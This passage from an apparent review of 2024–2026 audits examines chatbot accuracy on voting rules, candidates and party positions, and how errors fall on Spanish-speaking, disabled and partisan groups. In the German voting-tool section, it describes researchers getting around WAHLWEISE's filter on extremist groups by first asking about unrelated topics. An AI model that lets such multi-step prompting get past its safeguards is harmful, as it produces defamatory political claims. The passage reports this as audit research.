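The States United study found the most striking improvement. In its first round, 6.9 per cent of Google's answers and 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's contained a factual error, roughly 38 answers in all. The researchers found no factual errors in the second round, a few months later.

However, many of the answers in that second round could not have contained a factual error because they were only lists of links, although the linked pages might have contained errors. Google began replacing its written summaries of election topics with these lists around 2 February 2026, partway through the tests. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing were lists of links, as were many of those they collected without signing in. Based on the study's percentages, about 160 of the 402 answers were only links.

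That leaves about 240 written answers with no errors, which is still a good result. If the true error rate had been 3 per cent, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a thousand. A true rate of 1 per cent is harder to rule out, since it would produce a clean result about one time in eleven. These calculations treat the answers as independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than they suggest. The change of states may also explain some of the improvement since the first round. North Carolina, one of the three states that States United dropped, was among those where the models in the ISD audit did worst, but so was Arizona, which it kept.

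States United warns against reading too much into the zero. Its main concern is that the chatbots often failed to send voters to the official source. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4 per cent of its answers, and Google did so in 55.6 per cent of its written summaries. The rates rose to 88.2 per cent for ChatGPT and 100 per cent for Google when the researchers asked for the nearest polling place, which a chatbot can hardly answer any other way without the user's address. On the other questions, the rates were 33.6 per cent for ChatGPT and 50 per cent for Google. States United also marked many lists of candidates as incomplete.

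A missing referral matters more for some questions than for others. A voter who gets correct instructions for registering still has to find the registration website, and a search may bring up an unofficial one, whereas a voter who asks for the date of the general election needs only the answer "3 November". The measure is also rather strict about lists of links. States United scored them as zero because they contained no text recommending an official site, but the lists it collected without signing in had an average of 1.6 links to state government pages. A voter who clicked on one of those links might have found everything they needed. The referral rate therefore measures good practice and is only a loose guide to whether voters would have failed to find what they needed.

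### Old rules that most models repeated

Four of the 150 ordinary questions in the ISD audit gave especially bad results. Six models answered each of the four in two languages, and seven to nine of the 12 replies to each question were outdated or inaccurate. These four questions account for about a tenth of all the outdated and inaccurate replies in the two languages.

One of the four questions with the worst answers was whether a Pennsylvania voter would be told about a mistake on a mail ballot and be able to fix it. Every model, in at least one language, wrongly said that officials could reject a ballot just because the date on the outer envelope was missing or wrong. A federal appeals court had ruled in 2025 that officials could not reject a valid ballot for that reason alone. Another question, which asked directly what happens if a voter forgets the date, was not among the worst four.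 The models' answers about Utah's mail ballots, described earlier, were also better when the question named the rule.

In Minnesota, the models did worst on a question about the documents needed to apply for an absentee ballot. They often said that the voter's witness had to be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since a 2024 change in the law, any US citizen aged 18 or over can be the witness. In Arizona, they did worst on the question about ballot curing, where the problem was the outdated deadline described earlier. Seven of the 12 replies to that question were outdated or inaccurate. In Ohio, they did worst on whether someone who had missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. The models tended to oversimplify, sending voters to the wrong polling place and overstating the consequences of casting a provisional ballot in the wrong location.

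These errors would affect voters very differently, though they look alike in a table of scores. The Pennsylvania error is nearly harmless. A voter who reads it before posting a ballot will take care to write the date. One who has already posted an undated ballot may worry or call the election office unnecessarily, but the ballot is still valid.

The Minnesota error would cause no trouble for most voters in the state, who can easily find a registered voter to sign. But a Minnesotan studying in another state might look for a notary, when any adult citizen in the same student house could sign, and might give up. The Arizona error could lead to a voter's ballot not being counted, but only if the signature had failed the check and the voter then waited until the last days to fix it. The Ohio error could affect anyone who had recently moved and followed the directions to the wrong place.

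Some rarer mistakes were more dangerous. Muse Spark gave Arizona's primary as 4 August, although the state had moved it to 21 July, so a voter who relied on that date would have arrived two weeks late. Several replies suggested that anyone could return another person's ballot. Some states restrict this, and a person who followed that advice there could face criminal penalties.

The errors may have had different causes in different states. All the models did fairly badly in Arizona, where even GPT-5.5 gave complete answers only 70 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 per cent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 per cent in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues attribute these wide ranges to differences in the models' ability, while the narrow range in Arizona fits the earlier explanation that current information was hard to find. This reading is reasonable, although each score rests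 on a few dozen answers at most. If it is right, better official web pages would do most to fix the errors in Arizona, and better models would do most in Ohio and North Carolina.

### Harm and bias in the eyes of the raters

The 2024 audit is the only one of these that asked experts to judge harm and bias separately. One of the clearest cases of harm was Gemini's answer about 19121, a postcode in North Philadelphia where most residents are Black. Asked where to vote there, it replied, "There is no voting precinct in the United States with the code 19121." The raters voted unanimously that this was harmful and wrote that it raised concerns about voter suppression.

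The sentence may be literally true, since postcodes and voting precincts are different systems, but a resident could easily take it to mean that there was nowhere to vote. It is unclear how many people would have stayed at home as a result. Most adults in Philadelphia know that people in their neighbourhood vote, and many would have dismissed the reply and looked elsewhere, whereas a plausible but wrong address would have fooled more of them.

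The unanimous vote also reflected what the raters knew about the neighbourhood and the history of attempts to keep Black Americans from voting. That context is a good reason to take the answer seriously, but it is not evidence that Gemini treated Black neighbourhoods worse. Gemini was wrong about six of the seven postcodes in the test, and a comparison between groups would need many more postcodes.

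Raters agreed much less about bias, which had the highest share of evenly split votes. Angwin and colleagues required a majority, so these ties did not count towards the 13 per cent of answers rated biased. When a team asked how to vote by SMS in California, Mixtral began its reply with "¡Hablo español!" ("I speak Spanish!"). Two of the four raters called this biased because it assumed that someone asking about a discredited way of voting must be a Spanish speaker. Some raters also saw bias in Llama 2's false statement that only disabled people and those over 65 could vote by mail in Los Angeles, where any voter can. Others called answers biased when a model recommended an outside website that some people consider partisan.

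Raters could differ in this way because the definition was broad. It covered stereotypes, favouring one group over another, withholding information to a group's disadvantage, and showing a political preference that the facts do not support. A rater could apply it to the wording of an answer, its assumptions or the people it would affect. The false rule about voting by mail in Los Angeles shows no political preference, but it would have affected only younger, healthy voters. A rater could call it bias or simply a mistake, depending on which part of the definition they had in mind. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of political bias, and an even poorer measure of partisan tilt, which none of the raters tried to estimate.

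### Rumours are easier than rules

In 2024, raters unanimously accepted all five models' answers to only one of the 26 questions. In that question, an imaginary user feared that the 2020 election had been stolen and wanted evidence to convince others. Angwin and colleagues suspected that the companies had added special safeguards for that topic.

Two years later, chatbots still handled well-known falsehoods well. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 with common false claims, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. The center published the results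 in August as an expert brief. Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the brief, in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

The ISD audit had similar results. The six models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91 per cent of the leading questions in English, and affirmed it in only 4 of 300 replies. They did worse on claims that are harder to disprove. Five of the six failed to reject the suggestion behind a question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models do better on famous claims because many news articles and fact-checks cover them. If so, the models would do worse on a new rumour about a single county.

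The same models gave complete answers to only 71 per cent of ordinary questions in English. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a model can reject a false claim in one sentence, whereas a complete answer about mail voting must include every relevant deadline and condition. A reply that rejects a rumour can also contain other mistakes. Still, voters have little reason to trust a chatbot's answer about the deadline for fixing a signature just because it confidently and correctly rejected a conspiracy theory about voting machines.

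### Why error rates range from zero to above 13 per cent

The main results can be set side by side, although they measure different things:

| Audit | When tested | False or outdated answers | Answers that could harm or mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angwin and colleagues | January 2024 | 51% | 40% |
| CDT, voting with a disability | 2024 | more than a third | a quarter |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) | no separate count |
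| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | 0% | no separate count |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | 12% | no separate count; a further 16% incomplete |
| Study for Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | 13.9% | 5.9% |

The last three rows do not show a decline in quality from February to October 2026, because the ISD data alone can produce almost the whole range of recent results, depending on how errors are defined. The English error rate is about 6 per cent if only answers that were wrong for reasons other than age are counted, 12 per cent if outdated answers are added, and 29 per cent if incomplete ones are added as well.

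The choice of states affects the results as much. Outdated and inaccurate answers made up 7 per cent of the total for Georgia and 28 per cent for Ohio. De la Fuente and colleagues chose their ten states partly because of recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, which are when a chatbot is most likely to be out of date. They warn that results from these higher-risk states are not an estimate for the whole country. A national average would probably be lower, since many states had not changed their rules recently.

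Differences in question difficulty have an effect in the same direction. The date of a general election is the same throughout the country and appears on thousands of web pages. The rule for an Ohio voter who has moved and missed a deadline depends on several conditions, and far fewer pages explain it. States United asked mostly about basic matters, while more than half of ISD's ordinary questions concerned particular state rules or recent changes. Voters probably ask basic questions much more often, but those who ask the difficult ones are more likely to have a problem that could stop them from voting.

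The audits also tested different products. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google's summaries. OpenAI's and Google's models were the two best in the ISD audit, although the versions were different and Google's summaries are not the same product as Gemini. Even so, an audit that had also included Muse Spark or DeepSeek in early 2026 might well have found some errors. The 2024 models were older and weaker than any of these, so part of the fall from 51 per cent must be real progress. But the experts in 2024 also counted misleading answers as inaccurate, which States United did not.

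The correct answer can change between audits. Arizona moved its primary in early 2026, around the time of States United's second round. A chatbot that gave the date as 4 August could have been right when that round began but was wrong by the time ISD ran its tests in June.

OpenAI announced in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now draws on voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. ISD's figures for GPT-5.5 are four months older than that announcement, so they may not describe what ChatGPT's users saw in the last two weeks before the midterms.

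## Audits of chatbot answers on candidates and parties

Errors about candidates and parties usually have a more obvious loser than errors about voting rules. If a chatbot leaves someone off a list of candidates for governor, the omission hurts that person and helps the rivals a little. If it invents an expenses scandal, it harms one politician and that politician's party. An evaluator who records the name can often tell which side the error favors without knowing anything about the people who asked.

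The effect on votes may still be small. A candidate whom the chatbot left out still appears on the ballot, so the omission matters mainly to voters who have made up their minds before they see it. A false scandal is harder to correct because nothing on the ballot contradicts it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some voters that year treated chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, using them in place of news coverage, voter guides or social media.

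### Missing names in three states

In early 2026 States United asked ChatGPT and Google who was running for three state offices, and marked an answer incomplete if it left out known declared candidates. The researchers found no factual errors in that round of tests. The people the chatbots named were real candidates, so even an incomplete answer could pass a check for factual errors.

| Share of written answers with an incomplete list | Governor | Attorney general | Secretary of state |
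|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, all states | 88.9% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
| Google summaries, all states | 44.4% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Arizona, both products | 100% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Michigan, both products | 77.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Pennsylvania, both products | 44.4% | no election | no election |

These percentages probably come from very small samples. The figures for governor would fit 16 of 18 ChatGPT answers and 4 of 9 Google summaries. With samples this small, the differences between ChatGPT and Google for the two lesser offices could easily be chance, though the gap between Arizona and Michigan for those offices is harder to attribute to chance. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor, and others could still file. The measure is also strict when there are many candidates, because an answer that names eight of nine counts as incomplete, just like one that names two.

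ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia for these questions, averaging 5.6 Wikipedia links per answer about governors and more than six for the other offices. Answers about candidates almost never linked directly to a state's election site. States United calls the problem structural, because chatbots that search the web from time to time will lag behind new filings and withdrawals. It recommends connecting chatbots directly to the states' filing records.

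States United did not report which candidates or parties the chatbots left out, so its percentages don't show whether Democrats or Republicans were omitted more often. The chatbots probably omitted lesser-known candidates, since news sites and Wikipedia cover them least. In January and February, candidates were still competing for their party's nomination, so most omissions would have helped a better-known rival in the same party. An omission could help one party in the general election if it hurt the other party's stronger potential nominee, or if it left out a minor-party candidate who would have taken votes mainly from one side.

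### A voter guide for every county

Shortly before the midterms, Schaul and Duncan (2026) reported a much larger test for The Washington Post in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*. They asked six chatbots to list the races and candidates for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides the chatbots produced.

Every voter had a House race on the ballot, but 48 per cent of the guides did not say which congressional district the address was in, and 22 per cent of those that did named the wrong one. Overall, about 41 per cent of the guides had the right district and 11 per cent had the wrong one. A subheading in Wilkins (2026), *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, calls the 48 per cent figure "a nearly 48-percent error rate", which confuses missing answers with wrong ones. A voter who gets the wrong district, unlike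 one who gets none, has no reason to look it up.

Claude and Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, named the wrong district for more than one in five addresses. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but only because they usually gave no district.

The United States has about 3,100 counties, and the sample contained roughly one guide for each, regardless of population, so the rates describe addresses rather than voters. Most small counties lie within a single district, while the largest contain parts of many, so the average voter's chance of getting a wrong district may have been higher than 11 per cent. Small counties are also more Republican than large ones, so anyone calculating a partisan effect from these guides would first have to weight them by population.

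Giving a voter the wrong district does not inherently favor either party, because the error replaces both parties' nominees. Claude's answer for an address in Wyoming also favored neither party. It listed Curt Meier, a Republican, and Ana Cordova, a Democrat, as the candidates for the US Senate, but Meier was running for re-election as state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. ChatGPT listed a Senate race that did not exist for an address in Missouri, which would have taken some of the voter's time without losing them a vote.

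An answer about Maryland was more lopsided. Google's AI Mode placed an address from the 4th district in the 5th, and its answer presented Steny Hoyer, the 5th district's long-serving Democratic congressman, as facing an unnamed Republican challenger. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. The answer gave the reader a familiar Democratic name and no Republican one, although neither Hoyer nor his supposed opponent could appear on that reader's ballot.

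Voters would have noticed many of these mistakes when they saw the ballot. Someone who plans to vote for a candidate in the neighbouring district won't find the name, and will probably choose the same party's candidate instead, since the ballot shows party labels. The error could do more harm before then, because a person who wrongly believes they live in a safe district may decide not to vote, and a donor may send money to the wrong campaign.

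Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to voter-guide websites, many of them apparently written by AI. ChatGPT put Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing myvotega.com, whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and has since fixed the page. Another frequent source was the Ballot Brief. A former executive of Rumble, the video platform that also powers Trump's social network, Truth Social, produces the site largely with AI tools. That connection does not show that the site's mistakes favour Republicans, and its founder says it draws on official sources. Outdated maps may explain other errors, since several states, including Texas and California, had redrawn their districts after the 2024 election.

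### What Forum AI's 90 per cent combines

Forum AI, whose experts judge chatbots' answers about the news, found the highest failure rate of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on many topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90 per cent "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection".

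*Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an article in the newsletter anchorchange by one of Forum AI's experts, soon turned the larger figure into a headline claim that the tools are "wrong 90% of the time". The article itself is more careful, counting an answer as flawed if it gets a fact wrong, plainly favours one side or cites a news outlet that a foreign government controls. One answer can have several of these faults. At least 54 of every 100 election answers must therefore have failed without containing any factual error.

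Some of those failures would not affect any candidate. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That is a poor source, but the answer may have been correct. Only about 15 per cent of all the answers cited a state-controlled foreign outlet. Unless election answers were very different, most of those that failed without a factual error failed because of partisan lean or some other fault in their sources.

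An answer counts as a failure whether it leans towards Republicans or Democrats, so the 90 per cent figure cannot show which party gained. The 36 per cent figure is easier to interpret, but it does not show which party gained either. It is far above the 12 to 14 per cent that other researchers found for voting procedures in 2026, perhaps because questions about politicians and current disputes depend more on recent news.

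### Invented scandals in Europe

Three years earlier, two European non-profits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, had found similar mistakes when they tested Microsoft's Bing Chat before the October 2023 elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Nearly a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates, outdated candidates and invented controversies about real candidates. It avoided answering about 40 per cent of the time. Microsoft has since replaced Bing Chat with Copilot, so these rates are only of historical interest.

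The British think tank Demos found the same kinds of error before the Scottish Parliament election of 7 May 2026. For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), it tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika, a companion chatbot. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* (2026) reports factual errors in 34.1 per cent of responses. According to Robinson (2026), in *A Scottish Post*, Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March. About a quarter of the responses were partly accurate, and just under 9 per cent were entirely wrong.

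Error rates ranged from 9 per cent of responses for Grok to 21.8 per cent for Gemini, 46.2 per cent for ChatGPT and 56.4 per cent for Replika. Replika is a companion chatbot, which few people would consult about an election, and the average for the other three is about 26 per cent. With 75 questions each, the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is much too large to be chance. But when de la Fuente and colleagues tested models on American voting rules less than three months later, OpenAI's was the best and Grok was among the weaker ones. A good result in one country, or on one kind of question, therefore does not reliably predict a good result in another.

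Demos's examples include an invented candidate, a made-up expenses scandal and a made-up allegation of nepotism. In another case, a chatbot said a fraud investigation into the Scottish National Party (SNP) was still targeting people whom the authorities had already cleared. Like an outdated deadline, this answer may once have been correct, but the error could only hurt the SNP, whoever asked the question. The overall error rate does not show which parties the errors hurt, because it combines claims about politicians with wrong election dates and a false statement that voters needed identification. This one case also does not show that errors hurt the SNP more than its rivals.

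Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, on the same day. Summer, in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, describes a BBC Wales test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. Journalists posed as three fictional voters, whose profiles they had designed with a social research institute. They asked each chatbot whom to vote for, who the local candidates were and how the voting system worked. All six explained the system correctly, but several made mistakes about candidates and parties:

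- Claude said that Rhun ap Iorwerth had led Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, "until recently", although he was still its leader.
- Meta AI misrepresented the Liberal Democrats' plans for income tax.
- Gemini offered a list of likely candidates that included Hefin David, a Labour member who had died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was standing in a different constituency.

Each of these errors affects an identifiable party, but Summer gives examples rather than counts, which can't show whether the errors favoured any party overall. The voting system limits the harm from missing names, because Welsh voters chose a party's list rather than an individual candidate. A person who saw four of a party's six names could still vote for that party. Some answers gave no names for one or more parties, which is more serious because a reader might conclude that those parties weren't standing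 there.

All the chatbots in the test eventually recommended one or two parties to at least one of the fictional voters, though some refused at first. For two of the voters, the recommendations were generally similar and matched the politics in their profiles. The third was a floating voter, a single lorry driver in a rented flat who worried about the cost of living and the health service. ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru to this voter, while Grok chose the right-wing party Reform UK. Such advice can help a party even if every fact in the answer is true. However, one fictional voter is too little evidence to show that Grok tends to favour Reform.

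Chatbots also recommended candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, according to a study by the campaign group Ekō. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil*, an incident record with an AI-generated summary, names Meta AI, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the summary, the recommendations violated Brazilian electoral law, and the chatbots also gave users false or misleading information. The record contains no figures and does not name the recommended candidates, so it cannot be used to tell whether the chatbots favoured some candidates over others.

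### Party positions in German voting-advice tools

German voters have long used the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that compares their views with those of the parties. For the federal election of February 2025, each party declared whether it agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral on 38 statements. Researchers can check chatbot answers against these declarations and count the errors for each party.

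*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) compared the declarations with answers from Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, two AI tools that search party programmes and use a language model to write a reply. The researchers asked about five parties: the centre-left SPD and Greens, the centre-right CDU and FDP, and the right-wing AfD. They worded each question in two ways, one with a neutral option and one that asked only whether the party agreed.

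Wahl.Chat gave a different position from the party's own in 25 per cent of cases. The rate was highest for the Greens, at 32 per cent, and lowest for the AfD, at 21 per cent. Most of these differences involved a neutral position. Wahl.Chat completely reversed the party's position in 5.5 per cent of cases, most often for the CDU and FDP, at 7.9 per cent each.

These percentages correspond to about 21 reversals in 380 answers, of which the CDU and FDP had six each. If reversals had been equally likely for all five parties, those two would have had about eight together instead of 12, so the evidence of uneven treatment is weak. A single statement also accounts for four of the 12. Both parties agreed that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat gave the opposite answer in both wordings. It inferred the FDP's answer from the party's support for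 climate-friendly technology. A voter who cared mainly about keeping gas heating could have ruled out two parties that shared that view.

WAHLWEISE did much worse, matching the parties' declared positions only 46 per cent of the time, with rates for individual parties ranging from 38 to 50 per cent. The wording of the question had a large effect. When the researchers switched from the first wording to the second, WAHLWEISE changed 99 positions from agreement or neutrality to disagreement, and none in the other direction. The researchers also counted refusals and statements that there was no clear position as neutral, so some mismatches were failures to answer rather than false claims. Other mismatches could have misled voters about a major issue. WAHLWEISE said that the SPD, the party of Chancellor Olaf Scholz, either had no clear position on military aid to Ukraine or opposed it, although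 the SPD's programme explicitly supported it.

The most damaging answers linked the FDP to right-wing extremists. WAHLWEISE normally blocked questions about extremist groups, but the researchers got around the filter by first asking about education and digital policy and then asking which party was most likely to represent a group's values. For the banned extremist group Osnabrücker Landmark, the tool named the FDP and cited the "liberal and cosmopolitan attitude" of both. Few voters would ask such a question by accident, and the wording made the tool more likely to pick a party. But an opponent of the FDP could have produced the answer on purpose and shared a screenshot.

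Dormuth and colleagues also asked three language models, GPT-4o and two from DeepSeek, for their own views on the 38 statements, five times each. Some answered only after the researchers told them to act as a person or a voter. On average, their answers agreed with the Greens' positions 79 per cent of the time, and with those of the SPD and the Left Party about 76 per cent. Agreement was a little under half for the CDU and FDP and 28 per cent for the AfD.

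Wahl.Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model, misstated the AfD's positions least often and those of the Greens most often. These results do not support the assumption that a model makes more mistakes about the parties it disagrees with. The differences are small and come from one tool, but they are a reason to measure a model's opinions and its factual errors separately.

### Which parties chatbots mention most

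An answer can be free of errors and still give one party more attention than the others. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Damião, Almeida and colleagues measured this in the week before the European Parliament election in June 2024 and the US presidential election that November. They used automated browsers in five EU countries and 15 US counties to send neutral questions, such as whom to vote for, to four search engines, and also collected about 200 answers from ChatGPT and Copilot. They counted how often the results mentioned each group of parties and compared the groups' shares of mentions with polls, earlier election results and media coverage.

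In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions by Google's chatbot was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls, 32 points above its result in the previous election and 17 points above its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past results would predict, but no more than the media did. Both chatbots mentioned the Greens more than most of these benchmarks would predict, while ChatGPT mentioned the mainstream parties and the radical left somewhat less.

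In the United States, the search engines mentioned the two parties about equally, with a small but consistent advantage for Republicans. The difference was larger for issues. When the researchers asked Google which issues mattered most in the election, 83 per cent of those in its results were ones Republican voters cared about more. Without the economy, which matters to nearly everyone, the share was still 62 per cent. ChatGPT's choice of issues was closer to the priorities of the whole population.

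This is the only one of these studies that reports a direction of bias for every major political group, but it measures attention rather than error. A headline about a party's corruption trial counts as a mention in the same way as a link to its website. Damião and colleagues did not measure tone, though they cite earlier research in which visibility affected votes whether the coverage was good or bad. The result also depends on the benchmark, since ChatGPT gave the radical right too much attention relative to its polling but not relative to its news coverage. A chatbot that repeats the balance of news coverage will favour whichever party gets the most coverage.

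In the German study by Dormuth and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers agreed mostly with parties of the left when it was asked for opinions. In the European audit, the same model mentioned the radical right more often than that group's electoral strength would suggest. Both results can be true, because a model's answers can agree with one party and still mention another more often. Neither study alone can therefore establish which party ChatGPT helps.

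Robinson reports a similar count from Peec AI, which analysed answers to 5,000 neutral prompts about British politics. Reform UK appeared in 88 per cent of Google's AI Overviews, and its leader, Nigel Farage, got more mentions than the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Facebook was the most frequently cited source, ahead of the BBC. These figures have no benchmark like those Damião and colleagues used. Reform had led national polls for much of the previous year, so some of the attention may reflect its support.

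## Whether errors fall evenly on voter groups and parties

An average error rate does not show who gets the wrong answers. A chatbot that is wrong one time in ten overall may be right for nearly all English speakers and wrong for a third of Spanish speakers. Some researchers who compared the answers that different groups of voters would get found a clear gap between English and Spanish. Results on whether models' errors favour the left or the right are much harder to interpret.

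### Worse answers in Spanish

When de la Fuente and colleagues asked the six models their ordinary questions in Spanish, only 55 per cent of the answers were complete, compared with 71 per cent in English. With 900 answers in each language, the 16-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. GPT-5.5 lost 7 percentage points, Grok 10 and Claude Sonnet 14, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark each lost more than 20. Gemini was the second-best model in English, so a good score in one language does not guarantee one in the other. Muse Spark, the weakest, gave complete answers to only 38 per cent of the Spanish questions.

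About 64 per cent of the gap came from omissions. Spanish speakers more often got an answer that was right on the main point but left out a deadline, an accepted document or the option of a provisional ballot. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The rest came from outdated or inaccurate answers, which made up 12 per cent of answers in English and 18 per cent in Spanish. An audit that checked only for such errors would have found 6 points of the 16-point gap.

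One of the most ordinary questions, whether a person can vote by mail in a given state, had one of the worst results. The models gave complete answers 77 per cent of the time in English and 42 per cent in Spanish. Muse Spark's Spanish answer was complete only for Arizona, and DeepSeek's only for Colorado and Michigan. The English question for Michigan also asked whether voters had to request a ballot before every election, which invites a fuller answer, and the Spanish version did not. But this mismatch affected one state out of ten, so it can explain only a small part of the 35-point gap.

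The gap was widest in Minnesota, where 77 per cent of answers were complete in English and 50 per cent in Spanish. In Pennsylvania, 82 per cent of English answers were complete, the highest share of the ten states, but only 57 per cent of Spanish answers were. Spanish answers were not noticeably better for states with more Spanish speakers, although one might expect their election offices to publish more in Spanish.

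When the questions contained false claims about elections, the gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared. The models rejected the claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones, and Muse Spark did slightly better in Spanish. But the Spanish answers gave readers less help in checking the claims. They pointed to an official source 69 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent in English. One in six Spanish answers had no linked source, compared with about 3 per cent of English ones.

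Those missing links may partly explain the wider gap, because a model that cites nothing has probably answered from its training text without searching the web. On ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten of the Spanish answers without sources were complete. Literal translation caused other problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices.

De la Fuente and colleagues argue that general improvements in models will not close the gap on their own, because models often have the missing facts but fail to include them. In their results, the best model had the smallest gap, which suggests that general improvement helps, but Gemini's large drop shows that it may not be enough.

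### Answers about the wrong country

An earlier test found a smaller gap between Spanish and English answers. Before the 2024 election, the AI Democracy Projects and Factchequeado, a fact-checking group that serves Latino communities, asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might ask, in both languages. According to Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, 52 per cent of the Spanish answers and 43 per cent of the English answers contained inaccurate information. The difference is about 11 answers out of 125 in each language, which could easily be chance. Fact-checkers also counted broken links as inaccuracies, so some of the answers marked inaccurate may have contained no false statement about voting.

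The individual answers are more informative than the totals. One question was what it means to be a "federal only" voter, Arizona's term for someone who has not supplied the required proof of citizenship and so can vote only in federal elections. In Spanish, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, while Claude told the user to contact the election authorities in their country or region, giving Mexico and Venezuela as examples. The English answers were about the United States but were also wrong. Llama 3 connected the term with territories such as Puerto Rico, and Claude with people who had recently moved between states. An answer about Mexico was probably less harmful than the English ones, because a voter in Phoenix would quickly see that it was useless but might well believe one of the English answers.

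*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports a similar effect in English and Chinese. The study tested seven models on short questions that did not name a country, and found that the language of the question influenced which country's institutions the answer assumed. It did not measure whether users noticed or acted on the mismatch. Nearly all of ISD's questions named a state, so this effect can explain little of the Spanish gap in 2026. The effect matters more for real users, who may not think to say where they live.

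Whether a chatbot answers a question can also depend on the language it is asked in. Microsoft's Copilot had a safeguard meant to stop it from answering questions about elections. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that the safeguard blocked 93 per cent of English prompts about European Union elections but only 23 per cent of Greek ones. People who asked in Greek were therefore more likely to get an answer and more exposed to any mistakes in it.

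### Voters with disabilities

Disabled voters need information that other voters rarely ask for, such as whether they can return a ballot electronically or vote from a vehicle outside the polling place. For the CDT study *Generating Confusion* (July 2024), Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper wrote questions with help from disability rights experts and had specialists in elections and disability review the answers of five models. At least one fault, such as a false statement, an important omission or an evasion, appeared in 61 per cent of the answers.

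Answers about internet voting were slightly worse, with faults in two thirds of them and false information in 41 per cent. According to Mixtral, some voters in Alabama could return a ballot electronically, which the state did not allow. Several models made the opposite error about Colorado or North Carolina, where some disabled voters could do so. A voter misled about Alabama would discover the problem on trying to use the service, perhaps too late to arrange another way to vote, while a voter misled about Colorado might never try to use it.

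Asking the models for a better source did not work well either. When the researchers asked where to find authoritative information, almost half of the answers contained errors, including a recommendation to contact an organisation that did not exist.

Linzer and colleagues found almost no outright bias or discrimination in the models' answers, which often expressed support for disability rights. A reviewer who judged only their tone would therefore have missed the quarter of answers that could have discouraged or prevented someone from voting.

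The study does not show that disabled voters got worse answers than other people, because it had no comparison group. The AI Democracy Projects had found a higher rate of inaccurate answers to general voting questions six months earlier, but they used different questions, different raters and, in some cases, older models, so comparing the two results would not show whether errors fall unevenly. The main audits of 2026 did not provide a comparison either. ISD asked what to do in Texas if you are under 65 and cannot vote in person, which a disabled voter might well ask, but it did not report results for disabled voters as a group.

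The same wrong answer might harm disabled voters more than others. Linzer and colleagues cite figures from 2012 in which 7.2 per cent of registered voters with disabilities had no photo identification, compared with 4.5 per cent of other registered voters. On those figures, if a chatbot fails to mention the alternatives to photo identification, disabled voters who read its answer are about 60 per cent more likely than other voters to need the missing information.

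Some evidence suggests that models also give worse answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) placed short biographies of imaginary users before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and compared the answers of GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model. According to MIT News' *Study* (2026), the models did worse for users with weaker English, less formal education or origins outside the United States. None of the questions came from an election audit and all three models are now old, so it is uncertain whether a voter who writes poor English today is more likely to get a wrong deadline.

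### Whether invented statements lean left

The comparisons between languages concern groups of people. To find out whether errors have a political direction of their own, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, examined statements that models made up while answering questions about the news. They started with 21,727 articles about American politics, published between 2012 and 2022, which experts had labelled as left, centre or right. The method had five steps:

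1. Llama 3 wrote one neutral question about the main point of each article.
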